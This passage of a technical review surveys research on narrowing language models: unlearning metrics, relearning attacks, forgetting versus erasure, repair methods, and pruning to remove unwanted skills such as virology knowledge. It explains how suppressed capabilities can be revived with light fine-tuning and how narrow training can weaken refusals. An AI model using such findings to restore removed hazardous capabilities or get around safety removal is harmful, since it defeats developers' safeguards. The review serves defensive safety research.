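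Their measure, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), first estimates how much each weight matters for each kind of text. Let $W_{ij}$ be a weight in the original model, and let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the strength of its input on samples of the forget set and the retain set. Then

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight with a high $F$ is forget-critical, and one with a high $R$ is retain-critical. If $D$ is the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the measure is

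$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the weights with the highest importance.

Suppose a network has two weights, both of size 1. The first has an input strength of 3 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second has the reverse. Ignoring $\epsilon$, $F = (3, \tfrac{1}{3})$ and $R = (\tfrac{1}{3}, 3)$. An edit that changes only the first weight, by 0.5, has a FRAG of about $0.99 - 0.11 = 0.88$. A change of 5 to each weight moves the model 14 times as far, but its FRAG is zero because it changes both weights equally.

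Chen and colleagues compared both measures with the amount of knowledge that returned in 30 unlearned models, made with five methods. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that higher scores always went with less recovery. FRAG reached −0.78 and distance −0.36. One of the five methods was their own, which prunes forget-critical weights and so naturally scores well. Without that method, the correlation was −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

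The likely reason is that fine-tuning changes a weight only if the weight's input is active. If an edit affects weights whose inputs are mostly inactive on ordinary text, later training on ordinary text will barely change those weights. This protection is weaker when an attacker also has text from the forget set, because that text reactivates the inputs. However, the correlations above come from attacks that used both kinds of text.

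FRAG is more useful for screening than for proving erasure. It clearly separates selective edits from diffuse ones, but Chen and colleagues say it ranks the diffuse ones only coarsely. The 30 models tested all come from TOFU and two sizes of Llama. FRAG also needs a sample of the forget set, which is a problem when nobody has defined that set.

### Testing for everything else

A developer that used active scoping to remove virology knows to run relearning attacks on virology. With passive scoping, the forget set is everything outside the deployment, which no test suite can cover. The company with the Python model could test cooking, law, Korean and virology without thinking to test whether the model can still write a convincing letter from a bank.

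Testing a random sample of skills helps to some extent. If the company could draw 300 skills at random from a complete list and found that none had survived, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the skills had survived. But no complete list exists, and benchmarks over-represent subjects that are easy to test. Even 1% of what a general model can do is a lot, and it might include the skill that matters most. Each check is also expensive, because it needs its own fine-tuning runs and preferably its own baseline.

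A check based on Deeb and Roger's design would take less work. In one of their experiments, they made a model unlearn several groups of academic subjects, retrained it on four of the groups and tested it on a fifth that had little in common with them. Most of the fifth group's accuracy came back. The company could retrain its model on cooking, history and law, and see whether chemistry returns. A passively scoped model may have learned one general habit, such as failing at anything that doesn't look like Python, and retraining on a few subjects might break that habit for all of them. If chemistry returned, the company would know that the narrowing was shallow without testing every subject. If it didn't, chemistry might still be hidden in a way that retraining on other subjects doesn't undo.

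A sensible plan would combine this check with tests of a varied sample of harmless skills and thorough relearning tests for the few most dangerous skills. The company would then rely partly on a list of dangers, which passive scoping was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Measuring what the deployment loses

The test also has to check whether the model can still do its job. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) describe a way to measure unintended losses after further training. They did not design it for narrowing, but say it also works for compression and other changes to a model.

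CapTrack combines 28 existing benchmarks, cut down to about 19,300 test items. It compares each score with the original model's:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{original}}}{s_{\text{original}}}$$

A fall from 80 to 68 is therefore a change of −15%. Thede and colleagues call a loss of 1% to 5% minor, 5% to 10% moderate, 10% to 20% major, and anything larger catastrophic. They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, after training on legal or medical material. CapTrack divides the results into three groups. The examples in the table are averages for a model family after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, half of which was general material.

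| Group | What it covers | Examples of losses |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do with ideal prompts, including knowledge, reasoning and other languages | Llama: −29.4% on multilingual tests |
| WILL | What it does by default, including willingness to answer, completeness and style | Gemma: −54.9% on attempting tasks with missing details |
| HOW | How well it follows instructions, keeps to formats, uses tools and handles long conversations | Llama: −16.6% on multi-turn conversations |

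Ordinary benchmarks can miss losses like these. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data lost 16.4% on multilingual tests, but gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% on a test of following instructions. A developer who looked only at the last two scores would have seen no damage. If a company narrowed its Python model with similar results, it might first learn of the loss from customers who write their bug reports in Korean.

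Some losses do no harm. Legal training made most of the models less wordy, which some users of a coding assistant would welcome. Narrowing is meant to cause many losses, so an average over all 28 benchmarks would be misleading. The company would have to decide in advance which results should stay the same, which may fall and which should fall. Following instructions, producing valid formats, using tools and reading long inputs should stay the same. General knowledge of history should fall, but a lower CapTrack score would be only a starting point, since the knowledge could have been either suppressed or erased.

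The measurements have some uncertainty because another language model judges the answers for 14 of CapTrack's 52 metrics. Thede and colleagues compared ten judges and found that their estimates of change typically differed by about one percentage point, which is small compared with the losses in the table but as large as some of the minor ones. The company would also need its own tests, since no public benchmark covers the bug reports its customers write.

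## Whether training only on the intended task erases the rest

The simplest way to narrow the Python model would be to keep training it on Python and let catastrophic forgetting remove everything else. The company would need no forget set or special method, but the approach would work only if the forgetting lasted.

### A theorem prover that stopped using tools

Goedel-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, a general model, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined how this training affected tool calling, the ability to write a correctly formatted request to outside software such as a weather service or a database. On a standard test of function calls, accuracy fell from 89.4% in the general model to 4.6%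 in the specialised one.

Chung and colleagues then fine-tuned the specialised model on 100 examples of tool use, called traces, all about Lean, and its accuracy rose to 83.8%. In each trace, the model searches a library of theorems and uses what it finds in a proof.

Neither model could have written these traces alone, because the general model wrote poor Lean and the specialised one did not call tools. Chung and colleagues had the general model attempt the problems, kept its searches, discarded its proofs and had Goedel-Prover write new ones. About 18,000 of the resulting traces had a proof that passed the checker and used a theorem from the search. The researchers chose the 100 from these for quality and variety, and trained on them for 128 passes. Even counting repeats, that is 12,800 examples, less than 1% of the number that had suppressed the skill.

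| Model | Function calls correct | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| After 1.8 million mathematics examples | 4.6% | 95.8% |
| With 100 traces added | 83.8% | 21.7% |
| With 1,000 traces added | 83.5% | 36.3% |
| With 18,000 traces added | 80.2% | 49.2% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematics training suppressed tool use without erasing it. If the model had been learning the skill from scratch, more traces should have helped, but they didn't. The traces also used a single search tool, whereas the test requires a model to choose among functions and sometimes to call several at once. Accuracy on those simultaneous calls rose from 3.5% to 86.5%, and the model is unlikely to have learned to make them just by searching for theorems.

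The evidence has two weaknesses. Chung and colleagues stress that the traces use XML and the test uses JSON, but the trace they print has a JSON request inside XML tags, so the formats are more alike than that suggests. They also had no control model that had never learned to call tools. Tool calling is partly a matter of format, and a strong model might learn it from 100 good examples anyway. The case therefore shows that the skill took very little training to restore, which is what matters to an attacker, but not how much more training it would take to teach the skill for the first time.

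The model did not regain the ability to recognise when none of the available tools fits a request, which is tested in the last column of the table. The specialised model did well on these requests only because it rarely called any tool. After training on the traces, it called tools far too often, probably because every trace contained a call. It is unclear whether the mathematics training had erased the model's judgement about when to call a tool, or whether the new habit of calling tools hid it.

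Such a complete collapse is unusual. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the general models they came from and found that scores on general abilities had fallen by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Eight models tuned on mathematics still followed 52.7% of formatting instructions, down from 71.3%. Three models had been tuned to estimate nutrition from English descriptions of meals. When given a description in another language, they replied in that language 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%. A company that relied on ordinary fine-tuning to narrow a model would weaken some skills much more than others, and could not choose which.

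### Outputs change long before representations

One could reply that these developers stopped too early. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models far past the usual stopping point to see whether narrow training eventually erases what it first hides.

Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly what the model had learned. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule expands that symbol into a pair, further rules expand each symbol in the pair the same way, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible expansions at each level, which work like synonyms. They trained a model with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol from the grammar and fine-tuned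 the model on sequences that used only the other three. Nothing in the fine-tuning explicitly penalised the deleted expansions.

To test generation, they had the model write thousands of sequences and counted how often these used a deleted rule. The share started at one half and fell almost to zero. Rules close to the finished tokens disappeared first. If $m$ is the number of expansions kept and $\ell$ the level, counting up from the tokens, the time to suppression was roughly proportional to

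$$m^{\ell/2}$$

With three expansions kept, this gives 1.7, 3, 5.2 and 9 for the four levels, so the deepest rules took about five times as long to disappear as the shallowest. Luo and colleagues derive this pattern from the size of the first training update, but they say it is an open problem why the pattern holds later in training.

To test representation, they took a permitted sequence $x$ and made a copy $x'$ in which a deleted synonym replaced one of the expansions. A model that still knows the two are synonyms should process them almost identically. They measured this as

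$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{h}(x)\cdot\hat{h}(x')\right]$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the model's final activations, rescaled to a common size, and $d$ is how many there are. A value of 1 means that the model treats the two sequences as equivalent. The value stayed near 1 long after the deleted rules had vanished from the model's writing, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

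In between, the model could still understand text containing deleted rules, though it no longer used those rules in its own writing. When its context was full of deleted rules, it still predicted the next permitted token well. When Luo and colleagues had it complete a sequence whose first half contained deleted rules, it understood that half and continued in the permitted style. A Python model in this condition might never write about virology, even when prompted to, but could still understand a virology paper in its context well enough to turn it into a program.

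### Why the learning rate matters so much

Luo and colleagues explain the two timescales by how the weights move. They used Adam, a common training algorithm that changes each weight by about the learning rate, $\eta$, at every step. If the data consistently moves a weight in one direction, the weight moves by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the updates are in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the weight moves by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$.

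The narrow data consistently pushes the model away from writing deleted rules, but according to Luo and colleagues it neither damages nor preserves the model's representation of them. Only random drift, caused by the differences between one batch of examples and the next, wears that representation down. This gives

$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erode}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

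Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression three times as fast and erosion nine times as fast. Measurements at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, matched this prediction.

Luo and colleagues tested whether continued suppression of the deleted rules was eroding the model's representation of them. They changed the loss to ignore tokens to which the model already assigned a very low probability. This stopped further suppression, but the representation eroded on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause.

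Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can speed up erosion. With decay strength $\lambda$, each step multiplies a weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so a weight that nothing in the data maintains falls to about 37% of its original size after

$$t_{\text{decay}} \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}$$

steps. For $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 100,000 steps. In the grammar experiments, the representations disappeared after about this long if random drift had not already destroyed them. Suppression took as long as before.

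The table compares the three times in an invented case where a weight must move by 0.1 for the effect to occur.

| Learning rate | Steps if the pushes agree | Steps if the pushes are random | Weight decay time, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 3,300 | 11 million | 333,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 0.0003 | 333 | 111,000 | 33,000 |

Low learning rates, which developers normally prefer because they protect old abilities, are therefore a poor choice for narrowing. They delay the erosion of a skill much more than the suppression of the behaviour, so the developer sees the unwanted behaviour disappear and stops training while the skill is still there. Another common precaution is a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their original values. When strong enough, it kept the deleted rules' representations intact for the whole run.

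Luo and colleagues also restored the full grammar and measured how long the model took to relearn the deleted rules. Shortly after suppression, it relearned the rules at the three deeper levels much faster than a new model learned them. After the representations had eroded, it kept an advantage only at the deepest level and relearned the others more slowly than a new model did. Judged by relearning speed, most of the deleted rules were gone. But this was a single run, and relearning had begun to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued training made the deleted rules ever less likely, which took more steps to undo. Moderately slow relearning is therefore not enough to show that erosion has begun.

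### A language that became hard to relearn

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It had almost stopped writing French long before step 100. To test whether it could still understand French, they compared its activations on normal French sentences with its activations on shuffled versions of them. The two should be similar if the model cannot understand French, and they began to converge only after step 100.

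Luo and colleagues then tried to teach French back to models fine-tuned on English for 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps. Before the representations eroded, French came back almost immediately. From 1,000 steps on, relearning took much longer, almost as long as for the filtered-data baseline, a model trained only on English from the start. Because that baseline had never learned French, this is unusually direct evidence that narrow training can erase a skill. The results were similar when they removed English instead of French, and when they used English and Turkish.

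The erasure also took little training. Each step used about 33,000 tokens, so 1,000 steps used 33 million, or 1% of the text the model had learned from. If the same proportion held for large models, narrowing them by fine-tuning would add little to the compute needed to train them.

Training only on the intended task may not erase a model's other capabilities. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiments, so they have not shown that random drift erased the French. Weight decay can't explain the loss, since its timescale at their settings was about 167,000 steps and runs without it gave similar results.

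Model size may be part of the explanation. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) trained a small model on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. They found that a model trained close to the limit of what it can store has to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new, while a model with spare capacity can keep both. They also found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires many more steps. A model with 34 million parameters that has read over three billion tokens of two languages may have had little capacity left, and French would have been the obvious thing to overwrite. A much larger model learning a narrow task might not need to overwrite anything.

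There is little evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on Python files rewritten in a single formatting style, such as four-space indentation. They report a similar gap between the two timescales "in limited cases". The runs lasted 30,000 steps, and the lost skill was a way of laying out code, which is very different from knowledge of virology.

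### Facts that disappear together

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains why forgetting can look dramatic while most of the knowledge survives. Researchers use the term "spurious forgetting" for knowledge that seems lost but is still stored and recoverable. The paper reports a case that reversed on its own.

Researchers taught a small model biographies of 4,000 invented people, with details such as home town and employer. They split the people into two groups of 2,000 and the possible answers into two halves, one for each group. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though it never saw those people again, and then slowly declined as training continued. At the lowest point, it recalled 12% of the first group's facts, but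 it still ranked the right answer first for 86% of them when restricted to the correct half of the answers.

A simplified model shows what happened. The input that retrieves an old fact $a$ combines a part $\mu$ shared by all facts ("the home town of ...") with a part $e_a$ of its own (the person's name). The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the share of each. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the activation for that fact moves by

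$$\sqrt{\alpha}\,\Delta W \mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\Delta W e_a$$

The first term pushes every old fact equally towards the new answers, so the model stops giving the old answers, but the differences between the facts stay intact. The second term moves each fact separately and gradually scrambles them. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift common to all the old facts in the trained model, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

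The recovery comes from normalisation layers, which keep activations at a fixed size. A large common shift therefore makes the part that identifies each fact smaller. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift starts to hurt its recall of them too, so training reduces it.

Palit and colleagues also tested a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, on 422 facts, and it initially recalled 87% of them. They fine-tuned it on either invented people with random details or real products and their manufacturers. They then removed the strongest pattern from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix.

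| New facts | Steps | Old facts recalled | After removing the strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. With the real products, old facts kept disappearing even after the model had learned every new one. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. After 400 steps, recall had fallen by 32 points, and the edit restored 24 of them, so about three quarters of what seemed to be steadily forgotten was only hidden.

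This is discouraging for narrowing, because examples drawn from a single job have a lot in common, and that similarity produces a large common shift. If a company trains a model only on Python, the model might seem to forget more and more of its other skills while the training mainly hides them. However, the study covers facts in one real model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways too.

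Luo and colleagues attribute slow erosion to random drift, whereas Palit and colleagues attribute it to new facts systematically disturbing similar old ones, which would happen even without randomness. If the second explanation is right, the $1/\eta^2$ rule may not apply to factual knowledge, and unwanted subjects unlike Python might erode least. Palit and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate deepens the reversible collapse, so a developer who raised the rate and saw more forgetting could not assume that training had erased more.

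### Repairing the damage without retraining

Some researchers have restored lost abilities without any further training of the damaged model. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, need only the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They subtract one from the other and split the difference for each matrix into simple patterns, ranked by strength:

$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

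The method keeps the strong patterns, on the assumption that they contain the new skill, and discards the weak ones as training noise. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths were 9, 4, 1, 0.9 and 0.7, the median would be 1 and the cut-off about 2.86, so the method would keep only the first two.

Researchers fine-tuned two models, with three and four billion parameters, on seven tasks each, then ran each of the 14 resulting models through nine unrelated tests. The training improved more of the 126 scores than it damaged, with 55 rising by at least three points and 30 falling by at least that much. In the worst case, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions cut its score on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. A repair method undid 87.6% of that loss, which implies a score of about 82%. Across all the damaged scores, it undid 80.9%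 of the loss on average and kept 97.3% of the accuracy on the trained tasks.

Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest pattern, while Abro and Tahir restored abilities by keeping the strongest patterns and removing the rest. Both repairs can work if a common shift hides some abilities and accumulated noise disrupts others, but neither study tests this. If noise erodes representations, as Luo and colleagues think, Abro and Tahir's method might even reverse some real erosion, since the original weights show what the noise changed.

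Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the damaged model unchanged and attach a small network that corrects its activations. A second network, trained on repairs to other models, generates this attachment from the differences between the damaged model's activations and the original's. One of their test models was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to classify voice commands. After that training, its average score on 12 multiple-choice tests was about eight points lower, but its score on mathematics problems that required a written solution had dropped from 39.3% to zero. The attachment brought the mathematics score back to 35.8% without any training on that model. It adds only 0.13% to the model's size, so most of the mathematical ability must have been in the model already. Across six models, the method reached 93.4% of the original general scores. The repaired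 models beat the originals on several tests, so the repair network had also learned something about the tests, and the 93.4% figure somewhat overstates the recovery.

These repairs don't help an attacker much, because they all need the original model, and anyone who has that can simply use it. For the same reason, narrowing a publicly available model gives no protection against people willing to download the original. The repairs matter more as evidence that ordinary-length fine-tuning leaves most of the seemingly lost abilities in place. Someone with only the narrowed weights would need something like the 100 traces that revived tool use in Goedel-Prover.

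Narrow training can also weaken refusals, as described earlier, before it removes the knowledge they keep from users. After Abro and Tahir trained Llama-3.2-3B on a set of pronoun puzzles, it refused 75.5% of harmful requests, down from 88.0%. The effect is not consistent, since some of their other models refused more often after training, but the company would have to check for it. A Python model that refused less often but kept most of its original knowledge would be worse than the model the company started with.

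### What much longer training might do

If the results from small models carry over, a developer could narrow a model by training it on the intended task with a high learning rate and strong weight decay, and continuing long after the other skills disappear from its outputs. At the settings worked out above, weight decay needs about 100,000 steps, or 6.6 billion tokens at the batch size Luo and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-Coder. That is around 1% of what EleutherAI used to pretrain its 6.9-billion-parameter models. If noise erases the other skills, a developer could also add noise to the weights directly, as some researchers do before distillation.

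Losing needed skills is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of the extra training. Weight decay and random drift degrade anything the training data does not maintain, including skills that the deployment needs only occasionally. The Python model might lose its knowledge of a rarely used library, or its ability to read the Korean in a few customers' bug reports. The company could add examples of these, but examples can also preserve capabilities it wants to remove. Marek and colleagues found that mixing in text the original model had generated nearly eliminated forgetting, and a broad enough collection of bug reports might have some of the same effect.

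The opposite problem is that training on Python would maintain some of the skills the company wants to remove. In the artificial grammar, the model could do its new task perfectly without the deleted rules, but real skills overlap more. Python files contain English comments, statistics and scientific calculations, so training on them would keep reinforcing whatever parts of the network also support biology or persuasive writing. Those skills might never fade, however long the training lasted.

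None of these experiments follows a model with billions of parameters through both suppression and erosion. Goedel-Prover is large and had a lot of narrow training, but Chung and colleagues did not examine its representations or compare it with a model that had never used tools. Luo and colleagues made the right comparison, but only in a model about a thousandth the size of Goedel-Prover. A useful next experiment would train a mid-sized model on Python for hundreds of thousands of steps, save copies along the way, and test how much fine-tuning each copy needs to relearn a subject such as medicine, compared with a filtered-data baseline. If the amount needed levelled off well below that baseline, more training on the intended task would not be enough to erase the subject.

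## Whether pruning separates wanted skills from unwanted ones

Pruning deletes parts of a network rather than gradually weakening them through training. If a model stored its knowledge of virology in neurons it did not need for writing Python, a company that wanted the model only for Python could delete those neurons, and no prompt or light fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. The method therefore depends on whether skills occupy separate parts of a network.

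### Scoring the parts

The direct way to find out whether a neuron matters for Python is to remove it and see what happens. Let $L(\theta)$ be a model's average loss on Python text and $\theta_g^*$ its weights after setting all of neuron $g$'s connections to zero. Michaud and colleagues call the size of the change the ablation score:

$$s_g = \left|L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^*)\right|$$

They remove the lowest-scoring neurons first and continue until the network is as small as they want. A language model has too many neurons to test each one this way, so they estimate the score from the gradient. If $d_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $\theta_i$, the estimate is the size of the sum of slope times weight over all the neuron's connections:

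$$\hat{s}_g = \Big|\sum_{i \in g} d_i\,\theta_i\Big|$$

A single gradient calculation gives this estimate, called the attribution score, for every neuron at once.

Suppose a tiny model with weights $a$ and $b$ outputs $a + b$, the right answer is 3, and the loss is the squared error. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the loss is 0.25 and its slope with respect to each weight is −1.

| Part removed | True change in loss | Estimate from the gradient |
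|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6.00 | 2.0 |
| $b$ | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The estimates are too low, but they rank the parts correctly. If $b$ were 1, though, the model would be exactly right and the slope would be zero, so both estimates would be zero even though removing $a$ would raise the loss to 4. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the correlation between the logarithms of the true and estimated scores was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, which carries information between layers.

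Both scores also measure each part separately. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both get low scores and pruning may delete both. This is one reason pruning is usually followed by recovery training, a short period of further training on the wanted task.

Developers can also prepare a network for pruning. The group lasso adds a penalty to the loss during training:

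$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

The penalty adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Two weights of 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty if they belong to the same neuron, but 7 if they belong to different neurons. Training therefore favours putting a skill into fewer neurons. The penalty also pushes neurons with small weights toward zero as strongly as those with large weights, whereas ordinary weight decay gets weaker as a weight shrinks. A neuron that the wanted task does not use can therefore shrink to zero.

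### Why some narrow skills need broad training

The parity experiment mentioned earlier suggests why training a small model on Python alone, which would avoid the need for pruning, may not work. Michaud and colleagues gave networks inputs with 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit stood for a fixed set of four task bits, which the network had to learn. When only one control bit was on, the network had to output whether that bit's set contained an odd or even number of ones. When all four were on, it had to do the same for the 16 bits in the four sets combined.

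Most of the 27 networks that learned the 16-bit task with broad training did so within 200 million samples. None of the 40 networks trained on that task alone had learned it after two billion samples.

There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than guessing, so it gets no sign that it is close. But a network that has already learned the four small tasks only has to combine their answers.

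The effect of depth fits this explanation, because a network with two hidden layers can work out the small answers in the first and combine them in the second. Networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to match the deeper network's number of weights did not help, and only 16 of 40 succeeded. But even the shallow networks did better with broad training than networks trained on the 16-bit task alone, so combining earlier answers cannot be the whole explanation.

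Narrow training is enough in many domains. Michaud and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. If programming depends on simpler skills that a model learns elsewhere, the company would do better to start with a general model and prune it.

### Two skills in one small network

Michaud and colleagues then tested whether pruning could separate two unrelated skills. They trained networks on two families of parity tasks that used different bits. Each family had three small tasks and a nine-bit task that combined them. They tried to keep the first nine-bit task and remove the second, calculating the ablation scores only from examples of the first. This is passive scoping, since the method never used examples of the unwanted skill.

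Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly as pruning removed neurons, but 1,000 steps of recovery training restored it, even in more heavily pruned networks. That is too little training to learn the nine-bit task from scratch, so the pruned network must have kept part of the mechanism for it.

The same reasoning applies to the unwanted task. Michaud and colleagues pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to recover 98% accuracy on the wanted task. In many of these networks, a little training also brought back some of the unwanted skill, but in some the skill was gone. The outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. Before pruning, some neurons had high scores for tasks in both families.

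The group lasso worked much better. After training the network on the wanted task with this penalty for 10,000 steps, Michaud and colleagues could prune it further and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This result is consistent with erasure, since a network that had never learned the skill would also fail to learn it in such a short test.

The result is encouraging for passive scoping, but the setting was favourable because the two families had no bits in common, whereas Python and biology both use English and statistics. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of 10,000 extra steps of narrow training.

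### Handwritten digits and Python code

The next experiments used more natural tasks. Michaud and colleagues started with a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy and had 1,200 neurons in each of two hidden layers. They wanted a smaller network that recognised only even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning achieved this with fewer neurons and less data than distillation or training from scratch. Aggressive pruning could consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, while the other two methods could not. Pruning quickly and then repairing the damage often worked best.

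For language, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B using Python files. The loss rose quickly even when they removed relatively few neurons, but a little recovery training on Python brought it back down. The group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python, and pruning without it was more efficient overall. For a given final size and loss, pruning needed much less data than training a new model or distilling one from Llama-3.1-8B.

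Lower cost is a good reason to prune if the aim is a cheap Python model, but it doesn't show that pruning makes the model narrow. Michaud and colleagues did not test the pruned Llama outside Python, so it may still be able to answer questions about viruses. They also did not test whether the network pruned for even digits could still recognise a seven. Nor does lower cost show that pruning is safer than distillation, since a distilled student that starts from random weights has no old skills to remove.

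Another of their results suggests that the pruned Llama kept a lot. After a moderate amount of recovery training, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest scores. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream dimensions. When the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had a loss of 1.301.

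Choosing which neurons to prune made no lasting difference, which suggests that either the model had no separate neurons for Python and virology or the scores did not distinguish them. In both cases, the remaining neurons probably contained a broad sample of the original model's skills. Recovery training on Python may then have suppressed the other skills, much as narrow fine-tuning does.

Recovery training could also restore unwanted skills. Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on some forgotten facts brought back others, and a pruned model might recover similarly if pruning damaged components that many skills share. The choice of recovery data may therefore affect safety as well as performance.

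*FineScope* (Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to choose the data. Given about ten examples of the wanted subject, the method finds similar ones in a large mixed collection. It uses these to prune up to 35% of a model's parameters, then fine-tunes the model on answers written by the unpruned original or another strong model. This would make a retain set easy to assemble. But Marek and colleagues found that training on the original model's own text nearly eliminated forgetting, so a developer who wants a narrow model should check what the fine-tuning answers contain.

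### Neurons that serve several skills

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, give an example of why neurons are hard to sort by skill. They recorded activity in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model while it worked on Python problems and school mathematics. Two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and brackets also responded to numbers, so deleting them to remove coding ability would affect arithmetic too.

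Patterns across many neurons were easier to separate. For each neuron in a layer, Li and colleagues took the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its activity on mathematics questions. They then drew a box that contained every pattern of activity $v$ satisfying

$$\mu_i - \alpha\sigma_i < v_i < \mu_i + \alpha\sigma_i \quad \text{for every neuron } i$$

In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with $\alpha$ between about 15 and 20 contained the model's activity for nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the coding ones. Key Space Detection stops the model whenever its activity enters the box for a forbidden skill and returns a message that the query is invalid. In most tests, this reduced performance on the forbidden skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%.

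This method gates the skill but leaves it in the weights. The experiment does show that a model can use recognisably different patterns of activity for two skills even though the same neurons take part in both. A developer may therefore be able to detect a skill without being able to remove it.

An alternative is to edit directions in the weights that run across many neurons. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, add a small correction to each of a model's weight matrices. They train the corrections to reduce the gap

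$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

between a right answer $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$ to zero. For example, a model asked for the French for "hello" should find "adios" as likely as "bonjour". A second term discourages changes on general text. In Llama-3.2-1B, Fu and colleagues report removing target capabilities while preserving others, using corrections of rank two. They designed the method to study where capabilities are in a network. As a safety measure it looks fragile, because the training only has to make the model unable to prefer the right answer, and an attacker might reverse such a small correction with a little fine-tuning.

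The features of a sparse autoencoder, described earlier, are another set of parts that can be deleted. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* tested whether this could remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. Setting biology features to zero was ineffective. They had to be set to negative values, which caused failures on some biology questions with few side effects outside biology. Using several features at once removed knowledge of more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method.

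Zeroing the chosen features failed, which suggests that they did not contain all of the relevant knowledge. Pushing a feature to a negative value disturbs the model, so a model that then fails to answer may still have the knowledge it needs.

These experiments targeted named subjects. Hernandez's filter, which improved on LoRA fine-tuning and prompting, instead used sparse autoencoders for passive scoping. This doesn't require finding every biology feature, but wanted skills could be lost if the permitted set omits a feature they need. The filter also acts only on activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

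### Deleting experts

Some language models are built with clearer divisions between their parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Delcourt and colleagues caution that these experts don't specialize in particular subjects. In models with only a few experts per layer, the router's choice depends mainly on syntax.

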